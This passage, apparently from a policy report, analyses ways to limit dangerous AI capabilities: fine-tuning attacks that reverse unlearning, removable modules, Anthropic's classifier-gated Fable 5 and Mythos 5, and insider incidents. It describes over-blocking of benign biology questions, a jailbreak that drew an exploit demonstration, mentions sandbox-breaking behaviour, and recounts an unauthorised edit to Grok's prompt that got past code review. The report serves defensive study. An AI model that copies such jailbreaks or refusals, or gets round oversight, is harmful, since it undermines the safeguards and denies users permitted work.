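Deeb and Roger found that, after unlearning, made-up birthdays they had taught the model by fine-tuning were harder to recover than facts from pretraining. Researchers often test unlearning on facts planted this way, so their results may make the methods look more robust than they are.

### Unlearning in 2026

Researchers have since proposed many more methods, some designed to survive fine-tuning. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested ten earlier defenses, nearly all of them unlearning methods, by fine-tuning each model until it passed 60 percent on the WMDP biology questions. None of the unlearning methods stopped the model from relearning the material. At the fastest setting, the RMU version of Llama 3.1 8B took about 23 steps, and a version treated with TAR, a method built to resist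 tampering, took about 66. Ordinary Llama needed 10 steps to get from 48 percent to 60, so RMU added about 13 steps. The strongly filtered *Deep Ignorance* model took 126. The comparison is rough because that is a different model, but the result agrees with what O'Brien's team found.

Rosati and colleagues also proposed their own defense, which leaves the model's answers unchanged but rearranges the weights so that ordinary fine-tuning wrecks the model. At full strength, it prevented relearning at every setting they tried. They then proved that an attacker who understands this defense, or any of a broad class of similar ones, can get around it by enlarging the model, and that the effort required grows only in proportion to the added size. The defense might therefore stop a company that fine-tunes a model carelessly, but it offers little security against a capable state laboratory.

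Other researchers think they know why unlearning is so easy to reverse. According to Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, a model's activations vary a great deal along a few directions and only slightly along many others. Unlearning mainly changes the high-variance directions, and fine-tuning restores those soonest. They estimate the share of the change along direction k that an attacker reverses in T steps as

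share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−a·σₖ²·T)

where σₖ² is the variance along that direction and a is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance takes a hundred times as many steps to restore, so they aim the unlearning at low-variance directions instead.

They then ran a version of Deeb and Roger's test on the WMDP cybersecurity questions, where the original Llama model scored 57.6 percent. Fine-tuning raised the RMU model from 28.7 to 54.6 percent, but it raised their best model only from 25.9 to 31.6. Most of this improvement over RMU came from an older technique that they combined with their own. When they added their idea to plain RMU, the score after fine-tuning fell by less than a point.

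In *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute the fragility of unlearning to weights that played no part in the dangerous answers until they began suppressing them during unlearning. Their method limits how much such weights can change, so training has to alter the weights that produce the answers. On a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, biology accuracy was 30.9 percent after unlearning and only 31.5 percent after they retrained the model on a fifth of the removed material.

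This result would be more convincing if the retraining had been harsher. In the team's test on Llama 3 8B, an older comparison method called ELM reached only 41.2 percent. Rosati and colleagues pushed ELM past 60 percent on the very similar Llama 3.1 8B at all five training speeds they tried. Almost any defense looks durable against a gentle attack, and nobody can be confident in the newer methods until other researchers have tried hard to break them.

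In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) surveyed research up to the middle of 2026. They distinguish between suppressing an answer, weakening the model's internal representation of it, and true forgetting, which would make the model equivalent to one that had never trained on the material. They consider true forgetting the minimum useful defense for weapons knowledge, but none of the types of method they reviewed achieves it. Current unlearning therefore mostly restricts the use of a capability, even though it changes the model's weights. It may still help a company that controls who can fine-tune its model.

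### Giving dangerous knowledge a place of its own

Knowledge is hard to remove from a trained model because it is spread across weights that the model also needs for other things. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud and colleagues proposed controlling where a model stores knowledge during training. Training adjusts the model's weights using quantities called gradients. Gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments depending on the subject of the text, so that text about viruses, for example, changes only one region of the model.

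In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed this into a method called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, using biology as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. They reserved a small part of each block of the network for biology: one of the 32 attention heads, which carry information between words, and 64 of the 4,096 units that do most of the remaining processing.

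Suppose the next article is about cell division and is labeled as biology. The whole model predicts the text, and the software calculates an adjustment for every weight. It then sets the adjustments outside the reserved part to zero, so only the reserved part learns from the article. If the next article is about medieval France and is labeled as harmless, the software switches off the reserved part before the model predicts the text, so the rest of the model learns to predict it without that part. When the label is uncertain, the model trains normally and every weight can change. After training, the developer sets the weights in the reserved part to zero, which removes most of the model's knowledge of biology.

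The researchers then measured how much biology text it took to bring each model back to the level of one trained on everything. An RMU version needed 50 steps, or 13 million tokens. The SGTM model needed 350 steps, or 92 million tokens, the same as a model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science data. The original training set contained about 137 million tokens of biology (3.7 percent of 3.7 billion), so an attacker would need about two-thirds as much biology text to restore the SGTM model. That looks much more like teaching the subject again than recovering hidden knowledge.

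SGTM also handles missed documents better than a filter does. If a filter overlooks a dangerous document, the model learns from it. To test this with SGTM, Shilov and colleagues trained a smaller model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1 percent of the unlabelled amount. Once the reserved part starts to specialise in Spanish, most of what the model learns from unlabelled Spanish seems to be stored there too. Leakage into the rest of the model shrank as the models grew, although the largest had only 64 million parameters.

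With SGTM, the Wikipedia model needed about 5 or 6 percent more compute to reach the same general performance. The models were far too small to give meaningful answers to the WMDP questions, so the researchers measured how well they predicted text instead. Like a filtered model, an SGTM model could presumably still use dangerous information that someone pastes into the prompt.

### One module for each subject

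A company might want to give virologists the virology and security researchers the cybersecurity, without giving either group both. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed a method for this called GRAM. Each layer has a large core and several small modules, one for each sensitive subject. The layer's output is the sum of the parts that are switched on:

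output = E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + … + mₙEₙ(x)

Here E₁ is the core, the other E's are modules, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off.

On virology text, the core and the virology module are both active. The module learns from every batch, while the core learns from only some, about half in the main experiment. On ordinary text, the core always learns, and a random module is added on about a fifth of the batches so that the core learns to work both with and without one. Unlike SGTM, GRAM therefore lets labelled dangerous text change the core, which helps the model learn the subject but makes the separation less strict.

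The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with five models trained separately on filtered data, one with none of the four subjects and four with a single subject each. GRAM did about as well as the separate models on the subjects they had kept and about as badly on those they had removed, using a fifth of the training compute.

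They expressed the results as a compute ratio, which is how far through its training an ordinary model had got when it predicted the text equally well. A ratio of 1 means the model does as well as a fully trained one. When the team removed half the labels from the training data, GRAM scored 0.60 on the subjects it was supposed to lack, while filtering scored 0.85. A large part of predicting a virology paper is knowing English, so we can't tell from a score of 0.60 how much virology is left.

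The researchers also trained GRAM models at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Larger GRAM models fell further behind ordinary models on the missing subjects, and a fixed amount of fine-tuning restored less. Filtered models followed the same trend, which Rathi and Radford had also seen. However, the team trained only one model for each method at the two largest sizes, and the 5-billion-parameter GRAM model did oddly well on the virology it was supposed to keep. The researchers attribute this to a poor choice of settings.

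Roland and colleagues used only about half a million tokens for each missing subject in their fine-tuning attack, whereas O'Brien's team used 305 million, roughly 600 times as many. Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of what is missing. They also don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, or whether companies would accept the extra complexity.

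### Moving knowledge into removable experts

SGTM and GRAM both require a developer to train a model from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) describes a way to add a removable part to a finished model. The method works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router picks a few of them to process each token. Qwen3.5, one of the models used in the paper, has 256 experts in each layer and uses eight at a time.

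The REX method adds eight new experts to each layer. These start as copies of the experts that the model uses more for dangerous text than for ordinary text. The developer then trains the model on both kinds of text. Dangerous text updates only the new experts and the router, while ordinary text updates only the original experts and the router, with the new experts switched off. The original experts get no further training on dangerous text, so their knowledge of it fades. The developer then deletes the new experts and applies RMU lightly to remove what remains of that knowledge.

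In Qwen3.5, removing the new experts lowered WMDP biology accuracy from 80.8 to 32.4 percent and MMLU accuracy from 80.1 to 77.2 percent. Fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of general instructions raised biology accuracy from 44.1 to 78.3 percent in a model treated only with RMU, but only to 42.8 percent in the REX model. This result is impressive, but Jin and colleagues had an advantage only the developer would have. They put the new experts back before fine-tuning, so that the experts would absorb whatever the model learned about dangerous subjects, and then deleted them again.

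Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have the removed experts to put back. In another experiment, which is closer to this situation, the team fine-tuned the cleaned model without restoring the experts.

| Biology accuracy | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
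| The same model after ordinary fine-tuning | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| Fine-tuned with the new experts, which were then deleted | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |

On Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, ordinary fine-tuning returned accuracy almost exactly to its level before RMU, so only the drop of about 20 points from deleting the experts lasted. Life-science material had been removed from the fine-tuning text, so this wasn't an attempt to restore the knowledge. An attacker who fine-tuned on virology papers would presumably restore more of it.

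The method worked better on cybersecurity, where Qwen3.5 rose only from 28.2 to 35.9 percent in the same experiment, compared with 57.6 percent for the original model. REX probably improves on unlearning alone, but for biology it falls well short of a model that never learned the subject.

### A filtered model and a specialist copy

O'Brien's proposal to train a copy of a filtered model on the missing subject needs no unusual architecture. The developer only has to mix ordinary text into the fine-tuning data so that the copy doesn't lose its other knowledge. A variant that takes less compute leaves the filtered model unchanged and trains a small add-on, called an adapter, for each subject.

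Roland and colleagues compared both variants with GRAM, using the same amount of training compute. With complete labels, all three did about equally well at keeping the intended subjects and leaving out the others. That is a strong argument for the simpler approach, which a developer could adopt without redesigning its models. The developer could also add a specialist subject later, whereas GRAM's subjects have to be chosen before training starts.

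GRAM worked better than the adapters when more than one module was on. Its four modules can be switched on in any combination, which gives 16 versions of the model, whereas the adapters interfered with one another. GRAM was also much more robust to missing labels. When half of the data had no labels, the adapters' base model learned the dangerous subjects from the unlabelled text, as an imperfectly filtered model would, and also scored 0.85 on the subjects it was supposed to lack.

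The experiment may have favored adapters, as Roland and colleagues admit, because each subject had only about 40 million tokens of text. A small add-on might not absorb a much larger subject as well. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that a model learns a subject less well from later fine-tuning than from its original training data. If that is true of virology, the specialist copy would be a worse assistant for the scientists who need it.

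### The part the developer keeps

In 2024, Li and colleagues suggested that a company could offer an unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users, such as virologists and security professionals. Removable parts make this arrangement cheaper, because one training run produces both versions. The public copy lacks most or all of the dangerous capability, but the developer still has the module, experts or specialist copy that supplies it.

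For the developer's own staff, deleting the module from the public copy is only a limit on use, because an employee who can copy the module or switch it on can restore the capability without retraining the model.

The company's exposure depends on how it runs the system. Roland and colleagues found that they could restore the model's normal ability in a subject by raising one number, the weight given to that subject's module, from zero to one. If a company serves everybody from the same full model and switches modules on for approved accounts, a wrong setting is enough to give an unapproved user access to the virology module. Protection then depends on the software that checks accounts and the people who can change it, much as protection of the FBI's Section 702 data depended on its search tools and approval rules.

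A company can store a module separately from the rest of the model, which is an advantage over ordinary weights. Each module in the 800-million-parameter GRAM model had 49.2 million parameters, about 6 percent of the model's size. A company could keep a file that small on a few isolated machines and let only a handful of people use it. But a small file is also easier to steal, and anyone who already had the public model could use the stolen module to complete it.

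The company could instead destroy the module after training, but it would then lose the specialist version that made the module worth having. If it filters the training data, it can wait to make a specialist copy until a laboratory needs one. Until then, employees have nothing to switch on, though someone with the removed documents and enough computing time could still make the copy themselves.

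## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model under two sets of restrictions

A developer can also offer the public a restricted version of a model without removing anything from it. Anthropic did this in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, which anyone can use, and Claude Mythos 5, which only approved organisations can use. They have the same weights and differ only in which requests Anthropic's safeguards let through. Anthropic had already decided that filtering the training data would take too much useful science out of its models, so it was relying on use limits to contain the most capable model it had offered the public.

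### Mythos Preview

In early April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. The model was very good at finding vulnerabilities (flaws that leave software open to attack) and at writing exploits, the code that attacks them. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* reported that it had found bugs in every major operating system and web browser. One of them, a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, would have let an attacker remotely crash any machine running that system, which is known for its security. In another test, Mythos Preview reproduced vulnerabilities and wrote a working demonstration of an attack on the first attempt in 83.1 percent of cases.

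Anthropic gave the model to more than 40 organisations to find and fix flaws in their own code and in open-source software. Eleven of them, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, joined a defensive effort called Project Glasswing. About 150 organisations had received Mythos Preview by June, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026).

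Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous abilities in its models, told Axios that other companies would release similar models in six to 18 months. Holding Mythos Preview back could therefore only delay wide access to such abilities, and the delay was useful only if the chosen organisations used it to repair a lot of software. A hospital outside the programme depended on its suppliers being in it. Some people also got into Mythos Preview without authorisation. Graham added that Anthropic had never formally planned to put this version on general sale, so it gave up less by withholding the model than it may seem.

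### Training Opus 4.7 to be worse at hacking

On 16 April (the date ITPro gives), Anthropic released a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.7, to everyone. Anthropic said that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, which means it tried to hold back that skill while others improved. This is a mild form of capability avoidance. The announcement didn't explain the method. Anthropic also gave Opus 4.7 classifiers that block high-risk cyber requests, as practice for a later model as strong as Mythos Preview. Security professionals could apply to a new Cyber Verification Program to have fewer of their requests blocked.

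The model's system card, in which Anthropic reports its tests, gives a rough idea of whether the reduction worked. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by the blogger thezvi, collects the main scores. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles. In CyberGym, a model has to reproduce known flaws in real software, and in the third test it has to attack a version of the Firefox browser.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
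|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| CyberGym | 74% | 73% | 83% |
| Firefox, full exploit | 0.8% | 1.2% | 72% |

Opus 4.7 was clearly better than Opus 4.6 at ordinary software engineering. Hacking skill tends to rise with programming skill, so a successful reduction would produce roughly flat hacking scores. But Opus 4.6 had already scored 96 percent on Cybench, which left almost no room to improve, and Opus 4.7 partially exploited Firefox 45.2 percent of the time, up from 22.8 percent. These scores compare Opus 4.7 with other models, not with a version of itself trained without the reduction, so they can't show how much the reduction achieved. At best, it stopped the model from becoming much better at hacking than its predecessor, which anyone could already use.

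Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released that summer, offers a somewhat better test. Anthropic described it as "not specifically trained for cyber tasks" and attributed whatever hacking skill it had to general improvement. thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 5* that the model was comparable to Fable 5 on many benchmarks but somewhat weaker at hacking and biology, partly because Anthropic had avoided the relevant training. It was substantially worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting vulnerabilities. Developers who avoid training a dangerous capability hope for this kind of result, where the model is much worse at the dangerous task but nearly as good at most others.

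However, Opus 5 was also better at hacking than Opus 4.8, the model before it, although nobody had trained it specifically for that. Leaving out the training seems to slow improvement in hacking without stopping it, presumably because understanding code well also helps a model find weaknesses in it. Anthropic still gave Opus 5 almost the same cyber classifiers as Fable 5.

### Classifiers and the weaker model behind them

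Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave Mythos 5 to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Fable will help a user with a slow web page, but if the user then asks for an exploit, a safety classifier flags the request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the user gets a notice about the switch. Anthropic built classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which foreign developers had attempted on a large scale.

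This kind of fallback is better for innocent users than a refusal because they still get a competent answer. It is safe only if the weaker model can't do the dangerous task either. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reported that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. So Fable's use limits depend on a second model that never became good enough to be dangerous, which is close to a limit on creation. As Anthropic's cheaper models improve, the company will have to keep an old one running as the fallback or find another way to answer.

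In July, Anthropic published the four categories that its cyber classifiers try to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5 did with them |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Blocked |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, breaking into a client's network to test it | Blocked |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allowed many, blocked a large fraction |
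| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates | Allowed, apart from mistakes |

The second category causes the most trouble because a security firm hired to break into a bank's network does much the same things as a criminal. The difference is who is asking and whether the bank has agreed, which a classifier that reads only the conversation can't reliably detect. Anthropic therefore blocked these requests for everyone on Fable 5 and planned to give known professionals access through Mythos 5.

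The blocks in the third category come from what Anthropic calls a safety margin. Anthropic sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Someone who tricks a classifier a little will then usually get only a harmless answer that would otherwise have been blocked. Anthropic can widen the margin when it is unsure of the classifiers and narrow it later. It set a wider margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

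The biology blocks were even broader and covered most questions on the subject. One reason was an experiment with adeno-associated viruses, which scientists use to deliver gene therapies. Anthropic tested whether its models could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Without explicit training for the task, its Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein language models. This suggests that leaving a narrow set of virus data out of training may not make a model safe, because general biological reasoning was enough to beat tools built for proteins. But the experiment didn't test filtering directly, since a model trained without any virology might have done much worse.

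### Thirty days of customer records

Some attacks are visible only across many requests, each of which looks innocent. Anthropic announced that it would keep all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days to catch these attacks, including traffic from business customers. It promised not to train models on this data or use it for any purpose except safety, to log every time an employee looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

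To enforce limits on how its model could be used, Anthropic began collecting its customers' conversations, which it protected only by limiting how they could be used. A law firm worried about its clients' secrets now had to trust Anthropic's staff and security for a month, much as phone customers have to trust a company that stores their locations.

Customers complained, and Anthropic changed the arrangement in September. *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a system in which the records stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, and the customer's staff do any human review by default. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use the model with no retention. The new system is better for privacy, but it leaves some of the monitoring for misuse to the organisation whose employees may be misusing the model.

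### What the tests found before release

Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks many kinds of forbidden tasks. They found none in more than 1,000 hours. Another outside partner sent Fable harmful cyber requests one at a time, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none of them. In Anthropic's own hacking tests, where nobody tried to evade the classifiers, they kept Fable from making any progress.

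The UK's AI Security Institute did better than the bounty hunters, making progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial period of testing. Computer Weekly reported that the institute had got past the safeguards of every system it tested in earlier work, although the time it needed to find a universal jailbreak had grown from minutes to several hours over successive models. The bounty hunters' thousand hours is far longer, but skill probably matters more than time spent searching. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak. It hopes to make them so slow and expensive to find that it notices the attempt before anyone can use the result on a large scale.

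Anthropic also reported that Fable handed over to Opus 4.8 in less than 5 percent of sessions. That figure measures inconvenience rather than safety, and because it is an average over all users, it hides large differences between them. Someone writing marketing copy might never have seen a fallback, while a biologist at that time would have seen one almost constantly.

### Nineteen days offline

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's public release, the US government placed export controls on both models. The order barred foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

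The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. The researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an attack. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable to general release, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*.

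Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed no unusual capabilities. It gave the same problems to weaker models, and several, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion while its best products were off the market. But the claim is specific, and Amazon or the government could have checked it by running the same models. If the claim is right, an attacker who copied Amazon's method could have got the same help from models already on sale.

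Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway. It blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases, but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed, by Anthropic's account, that they were "extraordinarily strong." As Tom's Hardware pointed out, the classifier blocks prompts but doesn't remove the capability, so Fable can still find those vulnerabilities. The 99 percent figure is also for a technique Anthropic already knew about, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one.

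Still, the repair took less than three weeks and didn't change the model's weights. If Anthropic had tried to keep the skill out of Fable through training, it would presumably have needed a new training run, and the resulting model might have been worse at programming.

The government let some American organisations have Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the order. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, also gives 19 days, but counts to the end of the controls. Anthropic had negotiated with the White House and the Commerce Department for weeks, according to CyberScoop. In the resulting agreement, it promised to give government testers early access to important new models and their safeguards, to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, and to set aside computing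 power and staff for joint research. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

The episode is evidence for both sides of the argument about use limits. Anthropic could withdraw Fable worldwide because nobody else had the weights. If it had been an open-weight model, the order would have come three days too late. But defenders also lost access to both models because of a jailbreak that may have been harmless, and they had no say in the decision.

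### How serious is a jailbreak?

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge how bad the jailbreak was, which contributed to the trouble in June. In July, Anthropic proposed a severity scale from 0 to 4, which it had begun developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Assessors score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. The total sets the provisional level, which assessors may raise but not lower. If an attacker gains nothing over existing tools, the jailbreak gets a 0 and the scoring stops.

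Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a famous vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it before anyone else did would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would score 0, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell. Amazon's jailbreak would apparently also score 0 under this rule, if Anthropic's tests of the weaker models were sound. Anthropic has just lost 19 days of sales, so it has a commercial interest in such a rule, but the rule also makes sense, because blocking an answer that an attacker can get from ten other models mostly inconveniences people trying to repair software.

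The same reasoning favours use limits over creation limits, at least for hacking. If what counts as dangerous changes every few months, a developer needs a restriction it can change just as often. The weakness is that the standard only loosens, because each company can point to what its competitors already allow, and attackers can get more help each time one does.

### Loosening the blocks

Anthropic has mostly used this flexibility to block less. At launch, Fable sent almost every biology question to the weaker model, and some users' sessions stopped mid-task. The over-blocking became a running joke. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes one user's complaint that Fable "still refuses to answer how babies are made."

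On 7 August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that biology fallbacks had dropped by about 85 percent in testing. Staff had rewritten the rules used to train the classifier, with advice from internal and external experts, and retrained it. Users could now ask Fable about lab results, symptoms and school biology. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecule design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Fable remained unusable for professional drug development.

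Captopril, a blood pressure drug that Anthropic cited, is a good example of why those subjects are hard to divide. Scientists developed it by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make a victim's blood pressure collapse. A request to study such a toxin looks much the same whether it comes from a drug company or a poisoner. Anthropic said its tests showed that Fable 5 could give "significant uplift" to someone developing a biological weapon, which is a strong reason to accept some lost research.

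In September, Fable 5.1 began to help users find vulnerabilities but still refused to write exploits. Anthropic argues that finding a flaw and reporting it responsibly helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders learn what to repair. An exploit is more useful to attackers, because many organisations are slow to install updates. Axios reported that Mythos had needed only 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public. But an attacker who gets a list of flaws from Fable can still try to write the exploits with another model.

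Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with about 60 percent fewer blocked in cybersecurity and 40 percent fewer in biology. Fable 5.2 still blocks exploit writing, penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and most biology research. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked cybersecurity requests, and Opus 5 answers the biology ones.

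Taken together, the reductions are large. If the percentages applied to similar traffic, the share of the original blocks that remained in November would be

biology: (1 − 0.85) × (1 − 0.40) = 0.09

cybersecurity: (1 − 0.60) × (1 − 0.60) = 0.16

Fable 5.2 would block roughly a tenth as many biology requests as Fable 5 did at launch, and roughly a sixth as many cyber requests as Fable 5 did in the summer. These estimates are imprecise because Anthropic took the measurements on different products at different times.

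Anthropic says the safeguards in 5.2 are as robust as those in 5.1. That may well be true, since a better classifier can block fewer harmless requests and also let fewer dangerous ones through. But outsiders can't confirm it from a count of blocked requests. They would need to know how many dangerous requests get through, and only Anthropic has the traffic data.

### Who gets Mythos

A security firm or laboratory that needs what Fable blocks can apply for Mythos. The Cyber Verification Program is for defensive security work. Anthropic developed the Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists with the US government, and the version of Mythos they receive keeps the cyber restrictions. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations. By November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) was inviting applications from organisations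 doing useful work in either field.

Companies on Anthropic's enterprise plan can also use Mythos 5.2 without joining the cyber programme, through a product called Claude Security. It scans a company's code, reports vulnerabilities, suggests repairs and tracks whether they have been made. This is a clever way to limit use, because customers get the results of Mythos's search but can't converse freely with it, which makes it harder to ask for an exploit. Some misuse is still possible, since a dishonest customer might scan open-source code that other companies rely on.

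The benefit to defenders seems real. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, worked with Anthropic throughout the year to find flaws in the browser. Its engineer Brian Grinstead said that each round had left fewer and subtler bugs, yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled what Mythos 5.1 had achieved on the company's measures of vulnerability discovery. His praise appeared in Anthropic's publicity, but Mozilla has good reason to care whether the bugs are real. Pogorelec also reports that in Anthropic's test on 1,829 already public vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 percent and Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off rediscovered 81.3 percent.

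Those results also suggest that if Anthropic had kept the skill out of the model, Mozilla would have missed those flaws or found them later with another developer's model. Criminals would also have had to wait for another developer's model, but Graham estimates that the wait would have been short.

### Everything on one company's servers

Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* described the safeguards as a control that customers depend on but don't operate. Forrester also worried that Mythos would widen the gap between organisations that can afford good security and those that can't. Anthropic has since cut the price by a fifth, to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, but a small charity still has to get approval first.

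In June, Anthropic's customers discovered how much it can decide alone about restricting its models. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) drew attention to a passage in the system card about people using Fable to develop their own advanced language models. Fable would become less effective for those requests, without notifying the user or falling back to another model. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised, and Willison reported that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8 instead.

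Few people had been affected, and Anthropic backed down within days. But an operator who can change a model's answers from its own servers can do so for commercial reasons as well as for safety, and in this case the two were hard to separate. Users learned of the practice because Anthropic had documented it. It's not clear how they would have found out otherwise, since answers that have been quietly made worse look a lot like ordinary failures on hard problems.

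The case for restricting use is much stronger in cybersecurity than in biology. A software company can fix a flaw once it knows about it, and its users only have to install the update. Nobody can do the same for people exposed to a new virus. Hacking skill also seems hard to separate from programming skill, as Opus 5 shows, and programming is a large part of what Anthropic sells. By contrast, most of Fable's users never need detailed virology, and Fable won't discuss it with them anyway. They get about as much virology as they would from a model that had never learned any, but the knowledge is still in the weights. Keeping it there lets Anthropic serve approved scientists without training a second model.

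That arrangement depends on nobody stealing the weights. Since Fable and Mythos are the same model, a thief would have all of Mythos's capabilities and could fine-tune away any refusals Anthropic trained into it, though running it would still take powerful computers.

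## Insiders at AI companies: three incidents

The restrictions on Fable and Mythos work only as long as the people who run them leave them in place. Staff at Anthropic maintain the classifiers, staff at partners hand out accounts, and some people can reach the weights. Three incidents show what can go wrong with these kinds of access. Someone at xAI rewrote a chatbot's instructions. Outsiders used Mythos Preview through the credentials of one person at an Anthropic contractor. A Google engineer copied thousands of pages of confidential files.

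Nobody built a weapon in any of these cases, but they are useful for comparing safeguards. We can ask how each would have gone if the developer had never trained the capability, had removed it only from the public's copy of the model, or had required two people for any change to the restriction.

### An edit to Grok's instructions

A system prompt is text that the operator puts before every conversation to tell the model how to behave. It is an easy way to limit use because the operator can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model, but anyone else with permission to edit it can change those limits just as quickly.

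On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began telling people on X about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when they had asked about something else. In an explanation quoted by Gizmodo, xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning. The change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that the company didn't say what had happened to the staff involved. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February, when an xAI co-founder said an employee had told Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

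Outsiders have only xAI's word that these edits were unauthorised, and the company had an incentive to say so because Grok's behaviour was embarrassing. Whether or not they were authorised, edits of a few sentences changed what Grok told the public without any change to the model's weights.

Filtering the training data would hardly have helped. Even if Grok had never read about the conspiracy theory, whoever edited the prompt could have explained it there, just as the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models could answer biology questions once someone gave them the relevant abstract. Spreading propaganda takes only the ability to write fluent sentences, and no developer is going to remove that. Filtering out virology would help more, because whoever edited the prompt would also have to supply much of the missing knowledge.

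Removing a skill from only the public copy would also protect fairly well against someone who can edit the prompt but nothing else, provided the company stores the removed module elsewhere and doesn't just switch it off in software.

xAI already had roughly a two-person rule for prompt changes. The company admitted that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented," according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). A second reviewer is a real barrier only if the software refuses to publish a change without their approval. xAI promised further checks to keep employees from changing the prompt without review, and posted Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Publication lets outsiders spot a strange instruction, provided the published prompt is the one actually running. Publishing the detailed rules of a weapons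 classifier would be a worse idea, because attackers would like to read them.

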